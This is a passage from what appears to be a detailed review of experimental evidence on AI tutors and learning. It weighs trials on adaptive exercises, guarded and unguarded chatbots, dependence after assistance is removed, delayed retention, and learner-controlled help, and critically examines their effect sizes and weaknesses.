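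Chung and colleagues present the trial as evidence that conversations with a chatbot are a valuable guide to what a student should do next. However, the chats affect only the starting estimate in step 2, and the updates within a module are based on code edits. The trial also compared the whole program with a fixed order, not with a version that ignored the chats. In the researchers' simulations, removing everything a language model had contributed to the starting estimate lowered the average score for matching difficulty to skill only from 0.942 to 0.935, where 1 is a perfect match, so a simpler program might have done nearly as well.

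### How far the Taipei result holds

The course enrolled 1,047 students. Following their registered plan, Chung and colleagues excluded 94 who dropped out or missed the exam and 29 whom staff had flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year students, whose course was shorter and whose adaptive program started working only after a month. Those are sensible reasons to expect a smaller effect, and the two groups lost almost equal shares of students. But including the final-year students lowers the estimate to about 0.115 SD, which is not statistically significant. Even without them, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.28 SD. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence of a benefit but weak evidence of its size. It also has no exam scores for students who quit.

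Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement. The adaptive group solved about the same number of problems but spent more time and made more attempts, and controlling for either time or attempts removes almost all of the effect. But the time students spent was not randomised, and the researchers calculate that an unmeasured factor that moderately affected both effort and exam scores could explain the pattern.

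The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which take longer. The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by using a pilot study that had assigned difficulty at random, but this analysis included only 28 students. The estimated effect of harder problems was positive, and far too uncertain to rule difficulty out. Whatever the cause, the gain came with extra practice time. An adult with a few free evenings would want to know whether spending the same extra hours on a fixed course would work as well.

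The claim that 0.15 SD equals "six to nine months" of schooling needs even more caution. It relies on estimates that students in high-performing countries gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year, which makes 0.15 SD half to three-quarters of a year. Those estimates describe slow growth in broad skills, whereas someone who has never programmed should improve by much more than 0.15 SD on a Python exam during a five-month course. The adaptive group was therefore not six months ahead in Python, and the difference of three and a half marks better describes its advantage.

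Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, although the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. If the difference is real, it is encouraging for self-taught adults, who are often beginners. Beginners in both groups of the trial had the chatbot, so the result suggests only that beginners have more to gain from well-chosen exercises. It does not contradict Bracker and van Woudenberg's concern that assistants endanger beginners' autonomy most.

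Earlier results on adaptive ordering and related software are mixed. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons, of which 14 showed a significant benefit, 12 did not, and 5 gave mixed or conditional results. Many of the successful programs were compared with exercises in random order, which is a weaker baseline than a course planned by a teacher.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied pupils with less reason to make an effort than the students in Taipei, who were working towards a certificate they could use in college applications. The trial took place in daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The site used each pupil's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level.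 Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers, a precaution that Bastani and colleagues' 2025 experiment with unrestricted GPT-4 supports. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year overall and 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practised more. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers 0.14 SD, which is the second-year effect scaled up to describe pupils who stayed in the sessions all year. This may overstate the effect, because it assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit. None of these figures isolates the effect of the AI tutor, because the treated grades also got different exercises and a more uniform routine.

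Oreopoulos and Low judged what Khanmigo added by comparing their pupils' gain per hour of practice with that in an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI. Their pupils gained 0.0072 SD per hour, while the earlier study estimated 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. Comparing two studies is weaker evidence than randomly assigning pupils to use the AI tutor, but the comparison gives no sign that the AI added much.

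Message records from the second year suggest why. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. About 39 per cent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default, but pupils' use of it did not detectably change.

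Because so little conversation took place, the trial is better evidence about tailored practice than about tailored conversation. It is also a poor guide to how much a self-directed learner would talk to a tutor. The bookkeeper uses her tutor because she wants to understand inflation, whereas a child in a compulsory session may only want to finish the exercise.

### Children who hardly used a reading tutor

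Younger children used an AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 355 primary-school pupils. The software gave each child individual reading instruction and feedback, and schools had set aside time for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among the children who worked alone, 39 per cent in the first district and 47 per cent in the second never used it. Including those who never used it, the children who worked alone averaged about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The company that provides the software says benefits usually begin at 30 minutes a week.

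The other children had a human helper, who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers raised use of the software by one minute a week in the first district and about four in the second, with no measurable gain in reading. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that the researchers had thought children working alone might progress faster, because they would spend less time chatting. Among the children working alone, those who used the software tended to be higher achievers already. If self-taught adults behave similarly, tailored tools will mostly reach people who already study well.

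Pupils can use tutoring software much more when someone organises their practice, which self-directed learners have to do for themselves. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) tested a program in India that protected weekly practice time on Khan Academy, supervised pupils and monitored their progress. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

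### Tutors, classes and hints

The most favourable result for an AI tutor comes from a Harvard experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025), which gave undergraduates two physics lessons in randomised order, one with an AI tutor built for the course and one in a classroom. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learnt roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. The comparison was demanding because the class used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. But studying alone with a tutor differs from attending a class in pace, privacy and the amount of individual feedback, so the experiment does not show how much tailoring contributed. The immediate test also does not show what students remembered a month later.

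In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) compared tutoring by chat with pre-written hints on Eedi, a British mathematics platform. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools and lasted about two months. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave her either a hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or Google's LearnLM model, and a person checked each of the model's messages before the pupil saw it.

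The best measure of learning was the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered without help. They got it right 56 per cent of the time after a hint, 61 per cent after a chat with a human and 66 per cent after a chat with LearnLM. LearnLM's lead over human tutors could easily be chance (95 per cent credible interval −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points), but its lead over hints is much more certain. The hints already addressed the pupil's own mistake, so more accurate diagnosis is unlikely to explain all of LearnLM's advantage over them. Pupils in a chat also had to reply, and could keep going until they understood.

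Human supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. Their most common reason for stepping in was to adjust the pace before LearnLM's questions exasperated the pupil. A self-taught learner has no supervisor to do this, though she can stop the questions herself by asking for the answer.

### Personal explanations for adults

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested personalised explanations directly in *Turning Errors into Successes*. They paid 400 American adults, with an average age of about 40, to learn to turn word problems about fences into equations. All had just failed such a problem. After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation and another also saw a generic explanation with a diagram. In a third group, people who had made a mistake saw the generic explanation and a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about what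 they had done wrong. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which asked guiding questions until they could correct the equation themselves.

The personal explanations had no detectable benefit over the generic ones, and neither was reliably better than just showing the answer. On test questions similar to the practice problems, the chat group scored 0.24 SD higher than people who had received explanations. The researchers had predicted no such benefit. They had also expected the chats to make learning feel more burdensome, but participants found them more interesting and less frustrating than the alternatives.

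This is evidence against the idea that a tutor helps mainly by diagnosing each person's error. It is not evidence against tailoring in general, because the questions in the chat also depended on what the learner had written. The chats also took nearly twice as long, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The experiment had only three practice problems and a test in the same session, so it had little chance of detecting a slower benefit from personal explanations. Still, the result suggests that adults using a tutor would do better to ask for guiding questions than for a more personal explanation of what went wrong.

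### Examples that match the learner's interests

Tailoring can also change the examples without changing the subject or the difficulty. Google's Learn Your Way asks students for their school grade and an interest, such as sports, music or food. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrites a textbook chapter at the reading level for that grade and replaces some of its general examples. For a football fan, it explains markets through player transfers, with clubs as the buyers and sellers.

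*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Martín, Globerson and colleagues, 2025) compared Learn Your Way with an ordinary digital reader among 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. Google reports that the Learn Your Way group scored 11 percentage points higher. But Learn Your Way also included quizzes with feedback, questions within the text, narrated slides, audio lessons and mind maps. Recalling material to answer a question is one of Bjork's desirable difficulties, so the quizzes could have produced much of the gain without the tailored examples. A trial of tailoring alone would give both groups all of these features and change only the examples.

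Two smaller projects come closer to testing interests alone. *One-Topic-Doesn't-Fit-All* (2025) describes English reading tests that a language model rewrote to suit each student's interests. Comprehension and motivation improved, and some of the extra motivation lasted after students returned to ordinary texts. In *Learning in Context* (2025), people who spent 45 minutes on a module with personalised content did better on an immediate test than people given standard content. These results make it plausible that familiar examples help people engage with new material, but they do not show whether the benefit lasts for months.

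Familiar examples could also limit understanding. If the bookkeeper learns about inflation entirely through mortgages, she may understand why rising prices can help borrowers with fixed-rate loans but miss how they affect savers. Researchers could test for this by asking questions unrelated to the learner's interest. Learn Your Way starts from a fixed chapter, and Google Research says the rewriting keeps the scope of the original. A chatbot with stored notes about her house has no chapter to follow, so it can change which topics she learns about as well as how it explains them.

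### Volunteers in online courses

People who join a free online course resemble self-directed learners more than pupils do, because they choose the subject and can leave at any time. In an early trial with such learners, *The GPT Surprise* (2024), Nie and colleagues offered GPT-4 to some of the 5,831 people in an online programming class. They estimated that those who used it did better in the exam, but those offered it were less likely to take the exam. A tutor can therefore seem to raise scores among those who remain while more people leave. The trial tested access to a chatbot, not tailoring, and the model is now old.

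Some trials of tailoring have also recruited volunteers or working adults. Chung and colleagues list an experiment with 27,268 people in an online biology class. Answers were more accurate when software learnt which hints to give than when hints were random. Another experiment, from 2020, taught linear algebra to 1,987 Amazon employees. Employees whose activities were chosen by a program scored significantly better on a test than those who directed their own study.

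Of these results, Amazon's counts most against self-direction, because the software made better choices than the learners did. But the researchers had set the goal, and a learner who skipped a topic because she did not need it could get no credit for that choice on a linear algebra test. The adults in Asher and colleagues' study did not choose to learn fence equations either. The Taipei students had volunteered, but around 30 per cent gave a school or graduation requirement as their main motive, and all of them had to take the same ten modules in the same order, so they could not narrow what they studied.

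The choice of subjects also limits the evidence. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review whose answer is a "conditional yes", notes that research concentrates on mathematics, programming and other fields where answers are fairly easy to check. Adaptive exercises depend on such checks. The program in Taipei could count serious attempts because every problem had a test that the code either passed or failed. There is no such test if the bookkeeper asks why economists disagree about the causes of inflation, so software would need some other way to judge whether she is ready for a harder question.

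## Experiments that take the assistant away

If the bookkeeper gets a page of exercises right with her tutor open, she may have learnt the method or only copied the answers. Having her do a similar page with the tutor closed would show whether she had learnt the method.

Researchers let some people practise with an assistant and others without one, then test everyone without it. If the people who had the assistant score lower or give up sooner than the others, that is evidence of dependence. The comparison group is needed because almost everybody does worse without a tool than with it, so an unaided score is weak evidence by itself.

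Such a gap can have several causes. The assistant may have done work that would have taught the learner something, so that she missed a gain but lost nothing she already had. She may have become less inclined to try. Or an existing skill may have weakened, which researchers can show only if they also tested her at the start. A colonoscopy study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) may show weakened skill. Doctors working without AI had an adenoma detection rate of 28.4 per cent before their centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, so other changes over the same period could explain the fall.

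### A plain chatbot and a guarded one in a Turkish school

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most later work cites, run in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

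Classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had only their books and notes, others also had a plain chat window running GPT-4, and a third set of classes had the same model with instructions to give hints in small steps and never the full solution. For each problem, this guarded version also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from the teachers.

Both chatbots raised practice marks. Pupils with only books averaged 28 out of 100, those with the plain chatbot about 42, and those with the guarded one 65. In the exam, pupils with only books averaged 32 and those who had used the plain chatbot about 27. The difference of 5.4 marks, or about 0.2 SD, is the 17 per cent loss for which the study is known. The guarded tutor's estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.4 marks (95 per cent confidence interval about −3 to +2). The guardrails therefore prevented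 most of the harm, but pupils who had used the guarded tutor did not do measurably better in the exam than pupils with only books, even though their practice marks had been more than twice as high.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), investigates why. Pupils most often asked the plain chatbot simply for the answer, and when the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its mistakes lowered practice marks. But where its reasoning was wrong more often, pupils did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem, so false explanations probably did not cause the harm. Arithmetic errors, which pupils could have caught, lowered practice marks about as much as faulty reasoning did. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying its answers.

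If they are right, better models do not solve the problem. A current model would get nearly all of these exercises right, which would make copying more rewarding. Unlike the plain tutor, the guarded one gave hints and had the correct solutions, so we cannot tell from the exam results alone which of these protected the pupils. The analysis of errors suggests that the errors did little lasting damage, so the hints are the likelier explanation.

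Pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learnt less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. This fits the "autonomy self-deception" that Bracker and van Woudenberg describe. The experiment gives less support to the idea that assistants harm the least knowledgeable most, because neither chatbot significantly changed the spread of exam marks.

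PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, saying that students tend to use such tools as an "answer machine" for homework. These pupils had a reason to copy answers because their practice marks counted towards their grades. The bookkeeper doesn't have that reason, since she gets no marks for correct answers.

### Adults who lose the assistant without warning

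*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on problems. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and three more problems followed. Participants could skip any problem, and they knew that their pay did not depend on their answers.

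In the first experiment, 354 people did 12 fraction problems before the test. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the test problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

These figures leave out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. People with the AI could meet the second requirement by asking it for answers. The rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. In the extreme case, if everyone removed had scored zero on the test, including them would bring the averages to 54 per cent for the control group and 55 per cent for the AI group, eliminating the difference. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself.

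Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people to address this problem. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got none of them right or failed the attention check, about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to about a third of its former size but remained statistically significant, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of test problems and the control group 77 per cent. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

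The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. After five questions with or without the AI, the AI group answered 76 per cent of the test questions correctly and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent, where any answer given in under five seconds counted as skipped. This analysis included only 168 people.

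In all three experiments, the extra skipping amounts to about half of the gap in problems solved (9 percentage points out of 17, 3 out of 6, and 7 out of 13). Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the other half of the gap came from problems they attempted and got wrong. Missed practice may explain some of that half, at least with fractions. It explains the reading result poorly, because five questions can hardly teach an adult to read better. The AI group was probably trying less hard, even on the questions it answered.

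Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take and keep them from finding out what they can do alone, but they did not measure either effect. People may also have resented losing a useful tool without warning, and the control group would be much less annoyed at losing a sidebar of old solutions. Because the test came immediately, the experiments cannot show whether the reluctance lasts ten minutes or months.

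### People who took answers and people who took hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people did worst in the test.

| Main use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
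| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't establish that taking answers caused the damage or that asking for hints would have prevented it. Those who wanted to finish quickly would be likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later. The four groups scored similarly on the three easy fraction problems at the start, which is some reassurance, but three easy problems are a crude measure of skill and barely measure patience.

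The people who ignored the assistant practised without AI help, as the control group did, but solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems. The AI cannot have taught them anything, so the most likely explanation is that more able or more determined people chose to ignore it. If so, self-selection could also explain the 11-point difference between people who took hints and people who took answers.

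Stronger evidence comes from the Turkish school, where classes were randomly assigned easy access to answers. In both studies, hints avoided harm but added little. People who took hints in the fraction experiment did about as well as the control group, perhaps partly because the control group also saw the correct solution after each mistake. Hints look better when compared with no help at all. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), paid adults who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help.

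Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked more closely at what people say to an assistant. They gave adults end-game puzzles in Connect Four (139 people) or Othello (111 people), with GPT-5.5 available as a coach that would reveal the best next move on request. Participants then played similar puzzles alone.

People who had explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to play better alone afterwards (a correlation of +0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match), and people who had asked directly for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). People also tended to play better alone if the assistant had explained the current position (+0.23), and worse if it had told them the next move (−0.24). What a learner writes partly determines which kind of reply she gets. If the bookkeeper writes, "I think I multiply the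 rises because each one applies to the new price," the tutor can respond to her reasoning. If she only asks, "What's the total?", it may just give her a number.

These correlations are modest, and one of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in scores. They also share a weakness with the comparison between answers and hints, because somebody who already partly understands a game has more thinking to explain. Li and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding skilled players and recording everyone's first move before the assistant became available. They also cite an analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things to themselves moderately improved learning. That makes it more plausible that thinking aloud to a tutor helps, but to be sure, researchers would have to ask a random half of the participants to do it. Poulidis and colleagues randomised a related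 feature, whether learners could request help, in a 12-week chess programme.

### Tests after a week and after six weeks

Delayed tests matter most to someone building up knowledge over years, but few experiments include them, and the results of the two most informative ones conflict.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. The students were randomly assigned to use either ChatGPT (GPT-4) or books, articles and ordinary search. About 45 days later, they took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 per cent right and the others 68.5 per cent, a difference of 0.68 SD.

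This is a large effect, but the study has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though the two groups lost almost equal numbers. Nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test drew evenly on all of them, so it is unclear how much of it covered what a given student had studied. Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, caused by the loss of desirable difficulties. But there was no test straight after the talks, and his forgetting curves start both groups at 100 per cent, so the ChatGPT group may instead have learnt less in the first place.

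The ChatGPT group reported studying less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Barcaui finds that the group still scored 0.65 points lower out of 10 after adjusting for study time, compared with 1.1 points lower before. The adjustment deserves little confidence because students reported their own hours and the published figures are inconsistent. The means and standard deviations for study time imply a t statistic of about 11, but the paper gives 4.92.

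Study time also matters to an adult with few free evenings. Above the 20 per cent that guessing would earn on this test, the ChatGPT group retained about 11.7 percentage points per hour of study and the other group about 8.4. The comparison is crude, because it includes whatever students knew beforehand, and the first hours on any topic usually teach the most. It does suggest that stopping early held the ChatGPT users back more than inefficient study did. A learner who stopped early might lose nothing overall if she spent the saved hours on the next topic, but she would be worse off if she took the finished talk as proof that she knew the subject.

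Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, kept study time the same for everyone. At Middlebury College in the United States, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent of them did, nearly always ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI, and almost all returned a week later for another test and another essay, also without AI. They did not know there would be more tests.

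Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than those without it (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). The essays they wrote unaided after a week were also rated 0.24 SD better. The AI group had spent slightly less of its time writing and slightly more reading and searching, and enjoyed the work more.

The immediate gain is probably overstated, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Without those who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so rule-breaking did not distort that result. It is less certain, though, because chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 if AI had no effect. An earlier version by Contractor and Reyes, from July 2026, put the gain after a week at 5.1 points (0.27 SD), with a corresponding figure of about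 3 in 100. The evidence for a lasting benefit was therefore fairly firm in July but only suggestive in the October revision. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large loss like the one in Brazil.

The revision also changed the figures on how students used the AI. The July version classified 32 per cent of AI users as having it do the work for them. The October version put only 9 per cent, or six or seven people, in that group, and many more in a mixed category. Contractor and Reyes report that the students who had the AI do the work had lost their advantage in essay writing a week later, while those who used it to explain things stayed ahead on the test. That agrees with the other studies, but a group of six or seven people who chose their own approach adds little evidence.

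The difference in study time may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In the Middlebury laboratory, students had little else to do with any time the AI saved, so they read more. The Brazilian students could stop when the talk was ready. A self-taught adult is more like the Brazilian students because she can also stop whenever she likes, but she has no talk to finish and may have no obvious stopping point.

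The wider evidence leans towards a benefit. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave students AI while they learnt and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The average covers plain chatbots, guarded tutors and lessons with a teacher present, so it does not predict the effect of any one of them. In the July version of their paper, they observed that losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs that used it as a coach.

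None of these experiments shows what happens over months of regular use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. People did better with AI help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve between sessions, and their accuracy on new questions immediately after using the AI fell over the weeks. This decline is consistent with growing dependence, but boredom could also have caused it.

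### Would people who chose the subject behave differently?

The adults in the fraction experiments received about three dollars, regardless of their answers, for working on problems they had not chosen. Asking for the answer or skipping the problem was therefore a sensible way to finish. Their behaviour shows what people do when they want to be done with a task, but someone pursuing an interest usually wants more than to finish.

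Contractor and Reyes model this difference formally. A student divides her effort between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. An AI that explains things makes each hour of research more productive. If an AI writes the essay, her own work no longer improves the grade, so her only reason for effort is the value she places on knowing the subject. People who value that knowledge less therefore hand over more of the work to the AI. If the model is right, a self-taught adult, who has no grade to earn and wants the knowledge, should hand over less than a student and suffer less harm.

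The model is plausible but untested on such adults, and some evidence suggests that motivation protects learners only partly. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on an unaided test, although developers have more reason to learn a library than most adults have to learn fractions. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) reports that some people who practise programming by choice on an open website also seem to let AI replace their practice.

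Wanting to learn does not help a person who wrongly believes she is learning. The Turkish pupils misjudged their progress even though they took an exam after every practice session. The bookkeeper may go months without having to explain inflation to anyone, and the tutor's clear explanations could make her think she can. She can run a small version of these experiments on herself by closing the tutor, writing out why higher interest rates slow price rises, and then comparing her account with a textbook.

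Medical students come somewhat closer to her position, because their courses include what teachers call self-directed learning. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, each student prepared one case with a chatbot restricted to the curriculum and another by traditional means. Students did better in the group discussions that followed if they had prepared with the chatbot. On a later test, they averaged 1.7 out of 2 for the chatbot case and 1.5 for the other, a difference just short of statistical significance, though a two-point test can detect little. The curriculum still determined what they studied.

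All of these tests also give the learner the questions. An adult studying alone has to think of her own and notice when a confident explanation is wrong. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that none of the experiments it reviews, including those on Turkish pupils, fractions and programming, can substitute for a delayed test of whether people can check an AI's claims.

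## Experiments on who decides when help comes

The bookkeeper's tutor is always available, so she has to decide when to use it. Two experiments on whether learners decide this well seem to contradict each other. In one, chess players who could ask for help whenever they liked improved less than half as much as players who could not. In the other, university students who could question a tutor whenever they liked learnt more from a textbook than students who had to read alone first.

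### Chess players with a button

For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani recruited 216 chess club members to train online at home for 12 weeks. According to the educator Mirjam Glessmer, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), all had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn up to 150 dollars in bonuses on top of a basic 10. They had taken up chess by choice, which makes them more like self-taught adults than most participants in this research, but they had coaches who reminded them to practise.

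Everyone played against a chess program set to their own level. According to the study's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the software alerted players at critical positions that there was a best move but did not reveal it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. One of two randomly assigned groups also had a button that revealed the best move before they played, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

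During training, players with the button seemed to be better until the others caught up. By the end, players with the button had improved their unaided play by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the others. Tests some weeks later still showed a gap, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis gives two explanations for the loss. The first is that players who revealed a move skipped the search for it. Revealing a move did damage when the position was hard but within the player's reach, and made little difference when the move was trivial or far beyond the player. This fits the idea that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. But players chose which moves to reveal, so this breakdown is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups.

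The second explanation is that players with the button practised less, completing 24 per cent fewer training games. Many said that using the button made them feel they had accomplished less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24 per cent fewer games would cut a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent. Lost practice would then account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and what players did within each game would account for the other 19. Learning is not really proportional to practice, but the calculation suggests that a tutor could do much of its harm by making a hobby less satisfying, so that people practise less.

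### Who relied on it too much

Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last, when they were revealing one move in every three or four. Unlike the Turkish pupils whom Bastani and colleagues studied, who had not noticed that the chatbot was lowering their marks, the chess players knew that pressing the button so often was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." They pressed it anyway, so telling learners about the risk is unlikely to be enough.

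Beginners and advanced players both over-relied on the button, and skill did not reduce the harm. Bracker and van Woudenberg's professional editor stays autonomous because she can judge each correction, but a skilled player who can judge a suggested move may still be too tempted by it to look for her own. Motivation helped somewhat. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, though they still learnt less than similar players without the button. This partly supports Contractor and Reyes's model, in which the more people value knowing a subject, the less of the work they hand over.

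When the researchers asked which training they would prefer in future, 40 per cent of the button group chose "no tips", the most popular answer. Glessmer plausibly interprets this as a wish to escape temptation, but some players may just have found the automatic alerts annoying, and training without tips would have none.

Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. This is weak evidence that training with the button was better than no extra training, because those members were not randomly assigned and may have been less keen. It suggests that the button reduced the benefit of training rather than making people worse at chess.

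The experiment by Poulidis and his colleagues is good evidence that easy access to solutions can hold back even keen learners. It is much weaker evidence that choosing when to get help does, so it does not quite support their conclusion that software should decide when to help. The button let players choose the moment, but it also gave them the solution before they had tried to find it, whereas the other group saw solutions only after moving. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examines a similar use of AI on the website Lichess, where players can have a program analyse a finished game. Letting players choose the moment might have done no harm if the button had shown only that there was a best move to find, and revealing moves might have done plenty of harm even if the software had controlled the timing.

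### Students who could question a textbook

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected a result like the one in chess. They reasoned that students with a tutor open from the start would read too little, because students enjoy chatting more than reading, and that students made to read first would ask better questions.

The researchers tested this in a Berlin laboratory with 334 university students. Everyone first studied a short economics text and took a baseline test. The students then had 25 minutes with seven pages from an introductory economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the course material, and a third got the same tutor after ten minutes. Immediately afterward, they all took a multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and each correct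 answer earned 25 cents.

Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students with free access therefore scored 0.21 SD higher than those with delayed access, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers call this difference significant in their abstract but marginal in the paper itself. Its p-value is 0.066, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.42 SD. So the delay fairly clearly did not help much, but the evidence that it hurt is weaker.

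Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before sending their first message, and their messages became more frequent as the session went on. Students who had to wait usually wrote within about a minute of getting access, and their messages then became less frequent. The researchers suggest that confusion had built up while these students read alone, whereas students with free access could clear up difficulties as they arose. The total number of messages was similar, at about six with free access and seven with delayed access.

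Free access looks less beneficial when judged by what students asked for. Students who had it made somewhat more requests for summaries, simplified explanations and other memory aids, and fewer for explanations of concepts, although both differences are statistically marginal. Summaries may help with a multiple-choice test a few minutes later, but the test does not show whether these students would have understood the economics better a month later.

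Students were also poor judges of the best schedule. They thought one should read for 15 to 17 minutes before using a tutor, but the group that departed furthest from this did best. The Berlin students might therefore have done worse by acting on their beliefs about good study, unlike the chess players, whose beliefs were right but who failed to act on them.

Fischer and colleagues report that the tutor helped students with better self-regulation more, based on how much students said they put off important learning tasks and how important it was to them not to be bored during the experiment. The tutor raised scores by 0.50 SD among those who minded boredom less and had almost no effect on the rest. Students who procrastinated less also benefited more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers compared five such traits without correcting for the number of comparisons,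 and call the results "merely suggestive". The analysis also combines students with free and delayed access, so it cannot show whether self-disciplined students are the ones who benefit from controlling when help comes.

### Measuring autonomy in a physics course

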